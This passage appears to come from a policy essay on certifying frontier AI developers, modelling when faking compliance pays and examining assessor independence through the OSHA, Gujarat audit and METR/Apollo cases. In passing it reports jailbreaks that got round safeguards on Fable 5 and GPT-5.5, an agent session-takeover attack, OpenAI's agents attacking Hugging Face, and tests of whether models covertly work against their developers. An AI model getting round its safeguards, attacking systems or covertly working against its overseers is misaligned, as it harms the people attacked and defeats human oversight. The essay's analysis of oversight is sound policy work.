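|---|---|---|---|
| Complying | 60 | 60 | |
| Faking, with withdrawal on discovery | 75 | 55 | 0.175 |
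| Faking, with a fine but no withdrawal | 85 | 75 | 0.35 |

Making the certificate more valuable helps keep developers honest only if they can lose it. With reliable withdrawal, raising the benefit *B* to 200 lowers the break-even chance of discovery from 17.5% to about 11.7%. Without withdrawal, the break-even chance stays at 35% however large the benefit, because a developer that fakes doesn't risk losing it.

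A larger benefit also attracts worse applicants. A second developer might have to spend 300 to meet the standard, perhaps because it would need to rebuild its security from scratch. It would not comply for a benefit of 100 or 200, so it would either fake compliance or not apply. At a 20% chance of discovery, faking earns it 55 when the benefit is 100 and 135 when the benefit is 200. To keep it from applying, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 47.5% in the first case and 65% in the second. Doubling the benefit therefore makes it easier to keep Northfell honest but harder to keep the second developer out. Cutting the benefit to 30 would discourage the second developer, but Northfell would not spend 40 to earn 30, so the scheme would have no applicants.

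### What the model leaves out

The model treats compliance as all or nothing, whereas most developers could do a little more or a little less. Zhang and Xu model this choice for agents seeking access to platforms. In their model, risk falls as the agent's maker invests, and access depends on getting the risk down to a published threshold. If meeting the threshold takes more investment than the maker would otherwise have made, and access is worth the cost, the maker invests just enough to meet it. Suppose the risk is 100/(1 + *i*), where *i* is the investment, and the threshold is 20. The maker invests 4. A fifth unit would cut the risk to about 17 but bring no further access, so the maker has no reason to add it. Even when every developer has earned its certificate honestly, then, risks that would have been cheap to reduce can remain.

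The cost of faking and the chance of discovery are also linked, because a developer can spend more on a fake that is harder to discover. If Northfell raises its spending from 5 to 15 and this cuts the chance of discovery from 20% to 10%, faking is worth 90 − 15 − 10 = 65, which is again more than honesty is worth.

The break-even chance of discovery also depends on when the faking is discovered. The formula assumes that a faker who is caught loses the whole benefit, but if Northfell is caught at the end of the second year of a three-year certificate, it loses only the last third. The break-even chance then rises to about 26%.

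Real precautions may save the developer money by preventing accidents. If they save Northfell 20, its net cost of complying is 20 rather than 40, and honesty is more profitable once the chance of discovery passes 7.5%. But the scheme exists mainly to prevent the harm that unsafe models do to other people. Neither payoff includes that harm, so a developer could make the more profitable choice every time and still do far too little to prevent it.

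The penalty may also be small for the companies that matter most. FRONTIER's ordinary maximum of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, about 11% of the annual AI spending of a company at the bill's threshold for very large developers. The bill text from the US House of Representatives forbids developers to make knowingly false statements or convey a false impression in their public reports on new models, but it excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer that selected its most flattering tests would probably claim that excuse, and an official might find the claim hard to disprove.

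With fines of this size, most of the deterrence has to come from the threat of losing the certificate.

### Sites that stayed in after a death

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982 to certify workplaces with exemplary safety systems and low injury rates for their industries. In return, OSHA exempts these sites from routine inspections, though it still inspects after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. The top level, Star, is for sites that successfully protect their workers from death, injury and illness.

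The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 30 certified sites where 32 workers died between January 2003 and August 2008 (*OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*, 2009). OSHA's regional staff put five of the sites on conditional status for a year, and five more withdrew voluntarily. Seventeen stayed in the programme until their next scheduled review, and staff had not yet reviewed the other three because the accident investigations were still open. One site that stayed had three separate fatalities. Another kept its Star status after inspectors found ten violations related to a death, including seven serious ones and one involving discrepancies in the site's injury logs.

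Dangerous work sometimes kills people at well-run sites, so a death does not prove that a site's safety system was bad or that the site faked anything. But OSHA's rules required its regional offices to review a site's safety system after each death and decide whether the site should stay in the programme. GAO found no record in the programme's files that they had done so, and had to reconstruct their decisions from inspection files and interviews. OSHA headquarters had no practical way of knowing whether the regional offices were applying the rules.

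The model can take this into account. Let *w* be the chance that a developer loses its certificate after somebody discovers the fake. The condition for honesty becomes

*c* − *f* < *p*(*wB* + *P*).

Regional staff had reached a decision on 27 of the 30 sites, and five of those 27 (about 19%) left the programme. Under OSHA's manual, the agency is supposed to ask a failing site to withdraw, so some of the five may not have left entirely by choice. If fakers faced similar odds, with *w* at roughly 0.2, Northfell's break-even chance of discovery would rise from 17.5% to 29%. The analogy is rough because officials might treat proven fraud more harshly than a fatal accident.

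GAO found similar leniency over injury rates, which are harder to attribute to bad luck. In 2007, 12% of sites had at least one three-year average injury rate above their industry's average. One site's rate was 10.0, compared with an industry average of 2.4. Another stayed in the Star programme although its rate had been above the average in each of the previous four years. The rules called for a plan to lower the rate or a year of conditional status, but headquarters did not check that the regions had imposed either.

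The reported injury rates were also doubtful. In 35% of the sampled cases that GAO could compare, the rate a site reported for the year differed from the rate OSHA found on site. One site had reported a rate of zero when the actual rate was 1.7. In almost 80% of the cases GAO examined, the regional office visited without first obtaining the written approval it needed to see workers' medical information, so it could not verify the injury rate properly. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's rate requirement to press them not to report injuries. Others praised the programme, and at one site it had led to fixes for several hazards that workers had complained about for years.

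OSHA also had a reason to be lenient, because headquarters gave each region a target for new sites. The targets totalled 279 in 2008, and the regions approved 230. The regional administrator, who had to recommend new sites for approval, also decided whether to recommend keeping a site after a death. GAO does not say that the targets kept bad sites in the programme, but the pressure to add sites probably made regions less willing to remove them.

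The exemption from inspections can save an agency work, but running the programme also took resources, and GAO concluded that expanding it left OSHA with fewer for checking everyone else. In response to the report, OSHA's acting head told regional administrators in August 2009 to improve how they ran the programme (Barab 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). GAO's findings therefore describe the programme's first quarter-century and may not hold today.

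### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic's experience in June 2026 was almost the reverse. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defence partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, for general use. Three days later the US government forbade access by any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

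Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the June letter that lifted the controls by withdrawing an export licence requirement. No certificate was involved, but the case shows what can happen when a government takes away market access without saying beforehand what would cause it to do so.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. Whether that justified a shutdown is disputed. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full cyberattack abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos. In one case Fable 5 had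 produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and Anthropic found that every other model it tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and both sides have a stake in the answer.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no specific details of the concern. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. It also argued that no developer could release a new model if a single narrow workaround were enough to recall one. Anthropic is an interested party, but its argument points to a real gap. There was no published risk limit that Fable 5 had exceeded or that Anthropic could have aimed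 to stay below.

The loss was still large. Customers had to go elsewhere while the models were off, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* points out. Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Bove thinks the risk of another shutdown could hinder the listing, and he also mentions the company's government contracts as a reason for it to make peace.

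In response to the pressure, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research with the government. The Commerce Secretary listed further conditions, including that the company report malicious activity. A supporter of broad discretion could fairly say that the government got in under three weeks what legislation might have taken years to require.

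But the deterrent effect on other developers is weaker than the size of the loss suggests, because they could not tell which conduct to avoid. Let *q* be the chance that an honest developer loses its certificate anyway. Its payoff falls to (1 − *q*)*B* − *c*, and honesty now pays only when

*c* − *f* < *p*(*B* + *P*) − *qB*.

If *q* is 10%, Northfell's honest payoff drops from 60 to 50. Faking at a 20% chance of discovery is still worth 55, so the same penalty no longer keeps Northfell honest. Unpredictable withdrawal can therefore encourage cheating, even when the penalty is severe. Better evidence and clear criteria would lower *q* without helping developers that cheat.

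De Mooy proposes procedures that would help with this. Officials would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, give the developer a written explanation of any decision, and allow an appeal to a different authority. They could redact the explanation for national security reasons, but they could not withhold it entirely. FRONTIER's emergency orders would meet some of these demands. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to lift it once the developer met those conditions. The developer could also demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Unless the danger was too pressing, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order took effect.

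### Why a regulator may hesitate

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the official reason was a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. The Next Web notes that several outlets instead attributed the decision to industry criticism and worries that foreign rivals would catch up, but this was the outlets' own analysis.

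Whatever the reason in this case, any regulator would face the same pressures. De Mooy observes that universities, health systems and banks now build on frontier models, and that in June they learned a government decision could cut off a critical supplier without warning. If a hospital relies on a model to sort urgent cases, cancelling the developer's certificate could itself hurt people. It would also disrupt government agencies that use the model. An agency that certified the developer would also have to admit that it, or an assessor it had approved, might have made a mistake.

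Suppose that Northfell has faked part of its evidence. Officials estimate that leaving the certificate in place risks 30 worth of harm, while cancelling it would do 80 worth of harm to Northfell's customers. Since cancelling would do more harm than it prevented, they leave the certificate in place. Northfell can predict this. As more customers come to depend on it, officials become less likely to cancel the certificate, even though the benefit that cancellation would take away is growing.

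Smaller sanctions can avoid this problem. Officials could leave the current model running but bar Northfell from releasing the next one until an assessor had repeated the tests. If customers would lose only 10 from this, officials have no reason not to do it. Suppose that cancellation would take away Northfell's whole benefit of 100, but that officials would dare to use it in only one case out of ten. A developer caught faking would then expect to lose 10. If Northfell would lose 30 from the ban on new releases and officials would use it nine times out of ten, the expected loss is 27, which makes the milder sanction almost three times as strong a deterrent.

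De Mooy wants every federal review to end in one of a fixed set of outcomes. Officials could let the release proceed, attach conditions, limit who gets the model, delay it for a set time while they collect more evidence, or restrict it under a named legal power. The government already uses some of the middle options. The partial return of Mythos 5 was one example, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. De Mooy objects that nobody has published the criteria for choosing those partners, so a company left off the list cannot know how to get on it.

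Officials would also need a way to match the sanction to the fault. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of getting round a model's safeguards on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. Officials might require a repair within a month if a method scored low on all four, and impose immediate suspension if it scored high. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, mainly to guide developers' own responses. A regulator that adopted it unchanged would let the industry decide how serious its own faults were.

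In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, says that outside testers who find a problem "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Small sanctions are probably the most useful of those tools, because officials can use them often. But they cannot replace withdrawing a certificate altogether, because a developer that expects nothing worse than a series of repair deadlines may accept them as a routine part of doing business.

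### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A fake can also be discovered without an audit. Outsiders can stumble on a fault at any time, as Amazon's researchers did, and employees may know about it from the start. If the only risk is an audit with a 10% chance of exposing Northfell, faking is profitable. Now suppose that ten employees know about the fake and that each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Together with the audit, that brings the chance of discovery to 18.6%, just above the break-even point, so honesty becomes more profitable than faking.

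Real employees do not decide independently. If Northfell punishes the first person who complains, the other nine will notice, so protecting that person can do more good than you would expect from the 1%. Anonymity helps for the same reason.

FRONTIER would create a confidential channel through which developers and members of the public could report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. An employee could presumably use it as a member of the public. But the US House of Representatives text defines a critical safety incident as theft of or tampering with a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows greatly increased danger. The definition does not include rigging the evidence for a review. The official in charge must review every report from a developer but "may" review those from the public. The assessor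 would be a more promising route for an employee who knew about faked evidence, because a very large developer must give the assessor access to its staff.

Incident reports can still expose a fake indirectly. If a thief copies Northfell's model three months after an assessor praised its security, the assessor has good reason to look at the evidence again. Under the bill, a developer would have 72 hours to report such an incident to the Commerce Department. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

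A developer is tempted to hide incidents because the regulator relies on it to report them, and reporting them could lose it the certificate. OSHA's programme had this problem with injury rates, since a site that reported honestly could look worse than one that pressed its workers not to report injuries. A regulator can reduce the temptation by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident. If Northfell loses 10 for an incident it reports and 200 for one it is caught hiding, it does better to report whenever the chance of discovery is above 5%.

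That works only for incidents the developer knows about. FRONTIER's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A company that monitors its models poorly would therefore have less to report than one that monitors them well, and might look safer.

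## Who assesses the developer and who pays

A developer that fakes compliance runs a real risk only if the assessor is likely to notice and willing to report it. Both depend partly on who chooses the assessor and who pays. A government agency can do the review itself, or the developer can hire a private assessor, as companies hire their accountants. The government could also assign a private assessor and pay it from a fund that all developers pay into.

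### An assessor the developer hires

Suppose an assessor has three clients that each pay it $2 million a year, and one of them is Northfell, the invented developer. Even if Northfell makes no threats, the assessor knows that if it fails Northfell, it may lose a third of its income and the other two clients may start to wonder about their own reviews. If it wrongly passes Northfell, it loses nothing unless something goes wrong and somebody traces the failure back to the review.

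California's SB 813 does not let an assessor's fee depend on the result, so Northfell could not pay extra for a pass. It could still hire a different assessor the next year, which is probably the bigger worry.

Access to models can influence an assessor even if the developer pays it nothing. METR, a nonprofit that has tested models for several developers, is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that METR is not paid for its assessments. But the companies give METR extensive free use of their models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that cut off this access after a bad report would disrupt much more of METR's work than one project. METR could still test the developer's models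 once they were public, as it has done with some Chinese models, but it would lose early access to them.

An assessor who hopes to work for a developer also has a reason to be lenient, long before anyone offers a job. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) reports that median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. Dean Ball, the critic of licensing, announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. If a lenient report turns out to be wrong, it damages the reputation of the assessor's organization, but the person who wrote it may already work for the developer.

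The arrangement does have practical advantages. A developer can find a specialist quickly, and taxpayers don't have to pay for it.

### A public agency

An agency has no clients to lose, and a developer cannot replace it with a more lenient one. Its weakness is that it currently relies on developers to agree to give it access. America's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test frontier models under agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes as voluntary.

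These agreements have produced useful work. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another attack into a method that took over a user's session about half the time. But an agency that depends on an invitation may not be able to complete its assessment. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test whether the final version was secure, and OpenAI had no obligation to act on its findings.

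A law could give the agency a right of access, but other pressures would remain. Agency staff can leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they review. The agency's superiors may want a particular answer because the government buys the models or wants its domestic industry to succeed. The regional offices that ran the American workplace-safety scheme were lenient towards sites where workers had died, even though the offices had no fees at stake.

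### A private assessor paid from a common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press in July 2025, proposed that frontier developers pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of these companies, would recruit the founding contributors and provide the first money.

Pooling makes an assessor's income depend less on any one developer's opinion of it. If the industry runs the fund, it still has influence, because developers that disagree about most things may all prefer lenient assessors. If the government runs the fund, an assessor has to please officials to get its next assignment, and it could face the same political pressures as an agency. Rotating or random assignment would reduce this problem. Assessors would still need legal backing to get access, and developers could still hire their staff.

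Neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act goes this far, since both leave the developer to hire its own assessor.

### Shopping for leniency

Developers who choose their assessors might not always pick the most lenient. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole model an owner who seeks a certifier's approval to persuade users to adopt an idea or product of uncertain quality. Certifiers can discover the quality, but they differ in how much they care about the owner's interests compared with those of users. Users know how sympathetic each certifier is to the owner and discount its approval accordingly. The owner therefore chooses the most sympathetic certifier whose approval will still convince users.

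Suppose that a developer's safety score could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and that customers will buy only if they expect an average of at least 70. Developers certified by a certifier that passes every score above 40 will average 70, so this is the most lenient certifier that would still persuade customers to buy. If customers would settle for 60, the developer could use a certifier that passes every score above 20. This leads to one of Lerner and Tirole's main results, that the more attractive an owner's offering already is, the more lenient its certifier can be.

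This result is not very reassuring for frontier AI. The best-known developers have the least need for a strict assessor, although their models may be the most dangerous. Customers also have little reason to demand standards that reflect the risk to other people. The result also depends on users knowing which assessors are lenient. If every approved assessor's certificate looks the same to the public, a developer can choose the most lenient assessor without any disadvantage.

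Roland Strausz's *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2005) considers a producer who offers a certifier a bribe for a false certificate. If the certifier accepts, it loses its future income, because buyers discover the product's true quality and stop trusting the certifier. It stays honest only if that income is worth more than the bribe. Strausz concludes that honest certification needs high fees, possibly higher than a monopolist would charge if bribery were impossible. He also finds that honest certification tends towards a natural monopoly, because a certifier with more business has more to lose.

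Suppose one assessor makes a profit of $2 million a year from the whole market and, at a discount rate of 20%, values its future profits at $10 million. It would refuse a $6 million bribe if taking it meant losing those profits. If two assessors split the same market, each values its future profits at only $5 million, and either would accept. Competition has made certification less honest by giving each assessor less to lose. The bribe could also be a generous job offer, which is much harder to prosecute.

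The calculation assumes that someone discovers the false certificate. If the chance of discovery is only 50%, the single assessor expects to lose $5 million, so it accepts the $6 million too. A developer's poor protection against a rare catastrophe may stay hidden for years, so reputation alone is probably a weak safeguard.

### Rewarding assessors for looking

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) warn governments against paying assessors for each violation they find. They model a market in which the government sets safety targets and private regulators check whether AI companies meet them. Companies can cut corners on safety, and regulators can save money by checking badly. Both gradually adopt the strategies that have been most profitable.

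The difficulty arises because companies learn which regulators are careful. A company that expects a careful regulator will behave safely, so that regulator finds nothing and earns no bounty. Companies behave unsafely when they expect a careless regulator, but it fails to notice and earns no bounty either. Because careless regulators spend less on their work, they do better over time.

Bova and colleagues recommend what they call vigilant incentives. The government pays every regulator except those that it finds to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Suppose that careful work costs an assessor 10, that payment under either scheme is 30, and that the government discovers half of the violations an assessor misses. If developers behave safely only when the assessor is careful, the average payoffs are:

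| How the government pays | Careful assessor | Careless assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 for each violation found | −10 | 0 |
| 30 always, unless the government finds a missed violation | 20 | 15 |

With these numbers, vigilant incentives work as long as the government finds more than a third of the missed violations. The government therefore has to check some of the assessors' work, or pay someone else to, and it needs a way to tell a missed violation from a reasonable difference of opinion.

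### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best direct evidence on these questions comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required certain industrial plants to submit yearly environmental audits by private auditors. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

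The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers changed several things at once. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical teams then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with these re-checks.

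Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants in the control group broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from chimneys. Re-checks put the share at 59%. Reported readings clustered just below the legal limit, so the auditors were apparently writing down whatever number the plant needed. If the re-checks were right, at most 41 of every 93 passes were correct, and more than half were false.

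Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. The improvement therefore cannot have come simply from better auditors joining the reformed market, which shows that an auditor's honesty can depend on who pays.

The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants' readings usually vary) relative to the control group, a modest but real improvement. The worst polluters made the largest reductions. The plants evidently expected the regulator to act on the audit reports. Otherwise, honest audits could have produced only more accurate reports of the same pollution.

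The experiment cannot show which change had the largest effect, because treated plants received all the changes at once. Random assignment without re-checks might have produced auditors who no longer feared displeasing the plant but still had little reason to do the job properly. Bova and colleagues' model suggests that the re-checks were important, but their effect would still need to be tested separately.

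### A market with few developers and few assessors

Most parts of the Gujarat reform would be weaker for AI developers, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and perhaps a dozen organizations can examine them well. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors who could measure smoke.

Suppose a government wants to assign an assessor to Northfell from a pool of six. Two have former Northfell employees on staff, and a third specializes in biological weapons and cannot judge Northfell's computer security, which leaves three. If one of these does the review and another re-checks it, Northfell can guess quite well who will be involved this year and next. It could spend less on keeping good terms with all three than one false certificate would be worth. The re-checker may also hesitate to embarrass a colleague who will re-check its work next year.

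Re-checking an AI developer is also harder than re-checking a chimney. Two competent teams measuring particulates in the same chimney should get similar numbers, which can be compared with a legal limit, but two teams judging whether Northfell's precautions are adequate may honestly disagree. If the government pays assessors for agreeing with the re-check, they may learn to predict the other team's opinion and report that. This problem is smaller for narrow factual questions, such as whether Northfell ran the tests it reported or whether a known jailbreak still works, so payment for accuracy should probably start with those.

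Assessors may also hope for much better-paid jobs at the developers they review, which was not a problem for Gujarat's reform. A government could forbid assessors to join a developer for, say, two years after reviewing it. But because the pay gap is so large, capable people might then skip the assessor and join the developer straight away.

I don't think this means developers may as well choose their own assessors, because the temptation that Gujarat's reform removed is stronger in a small market, where each client makes up a larger share of an assessor's income. A reasonable compromise would be to assign the main reviews to private organizations and have a public agency do the re-checks, since the agency does not compete with them for work.

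### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying in its post that the work would also support its commitments under the White House Accord.

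The announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length, set out quite different jobs.

| Assessor | First task | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | A broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, if the two sides agree on the scope |
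| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | About eight more weeks in early 2027, with wider access |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Publication of findings as the work continues |

None of this is certification, because no assessor will state that OpenAI meets a standard. As thezvi points out, no assessor will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments either.

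OpenAI chose the assessors. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI must also approve each member of the research team and can choose which employees the team speaks to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the one METR had proposed, but METR would set its own priorities within the selected training run. This is consistent with OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, which describes outside teams applying their own methods.

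The follow-on work in the table creates a subtler pressure. METR and Transluce may be writing up their first findings while hoping for a second assessment, and Transluce already knows that the second would come with better access. Both may report exactly what they find, but guaranteeing the second assessment regardless of the first one's findings would remove the doubt, and an honest developer would lose very little by it.

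Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learned from employees, unless it can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.

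Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. Weeks before the announcement, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, current employees have reason to be careful, and an assessor depends heavily on employees willing to point out problems.

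OpenAI argues in its defence that nobody has yet agreed on standards for this kind of assessment. It told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That is fair for a voluntary pilot, but it would be a poor model for a compulsory scheme.

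Anthropic also chose its own assessors, but it gave METR more freedom. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and that METR can publicly challenge redactions. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to keep Anthropic happy, even if Anthropic never intended this.

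### The evaluators' own rules

The assessors have tried to write standards themselves. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organizations whose chair is also head of governance at Transluce. In September, more than 100 people signed the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter asking that frontier developers not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them. The signatories also want evaluators to refuse any reward that depends on their findings and to have funding that will continue after an unflattering report.

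This last condition is perhaps the most useful, because an evaluator whose fee does not depend on the result can still worry about next year's budget. A common fund would meet this condition more easily than separate contracts would.

The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist. It prohibits the developer from controlling the evaluator organizationally or financially, and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

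Joe Bak-Coleman thinks this is far too weak. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he objects first to the evaluators' funding. Many of them grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it will do the most good and has given a lot of attention to dangers from AI. He says billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would accept a similar arrangement for oil or tobacco companies.

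Outside assessors can have personal ties to the developers they assess. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to judge their models.

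Shared donors could sway a judgement in either direction. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer reassuring reports, while one who gives because of fears about AI might welcome alarming ones. Bak-Coleman presents evidence of possible conflicts of interest, but not of an evaluator changing a finding. He says his point is about structure and public trust, not individual motives.

People involved in the Forum responded to that post by pointing him to AEF-1. He replied with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which makes a more specific and, I think, stronger criticism. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or who is negotiating for a job there, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing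 interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. His source is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have revealed the talks even though the checklist did not cover them. He also found that the checklist for a report evaluating OpenAI omitted a METR contributor's recent employment at the company. METR disclosed more than the standard required in the first case but apparently not in the second, which is a good reason to tighten the standard.

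AEF-1 also bars the developer under review from controlling its assessor, but does not expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule Goodfire out. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a rival's investment could make an assessor too harsh as easily as too lenient. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, according to thezvi. Declining such an offer is some evidence of independence, but an assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it is assessing has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

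Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The checklist could ask about the past four years and about talks over future jobs, and it could treat competitors the same way as the developer. A stricter rule could let conflicted staff contribute what they know but stop them from voting on conclusions, as the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology do for the panels that write their medical guidelines. This rule would suit a small field better than excluding everyone with a connection.

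Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot stop evaluators from being influenced by the hope of future access. He is probably right, because a disclosure form cannot make a developer give a critical evaluator access again.

### What accreditation can add

After surveying 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends a more general form of disclosure, in which every evaluation report states who the auditor is, what resources it had and who reviewed the work. Readers could then discount a report from an assessor with obvious conflicts of interest. But most readers can't judge how much to discount it, whereas with accreditation, someone with more expertise has at least looked at the assessor.

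Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House Accord calls for independent assessment without saying who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. In her example, two developers could both keep their promise even if one hired a rigorous assessor and the other hired a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from a rule that required them. Her example is still a good one, because few people judge their own work harshly.

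Accreditation of this kind already exists for certifiers of AI management systems. It can exclude assessors that lack skills or have obvious conflicts of interest, but it does not normally change who hires and pays them. The one-year certificates that European Accreditation rejected suggest that accredited firms worry about their clients' money too. Gujarat's auditors also needed official approval, and most had it while they were reporting that dirty chimneys were clean.

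## How a review is carried out

Even a competent and independent assessor depends on the developer for most of its evidence. A review begins with an agreement on scope, continues with documents, interviews and tests, and ends with a decision and a published report. The developer has some control over the evidence at every step. Suppose an accredited assessor has a few months to decide whether Northfell, the fictional developer, meets the standard.

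### Scope and criteria

Northfell and the assessor first agree on what the review will cover. Northfell hands over its safety framework, a list of its models and an organization chart, and the assessor drafts its questions. Only Northfell's staff know whether the list of models is complete.

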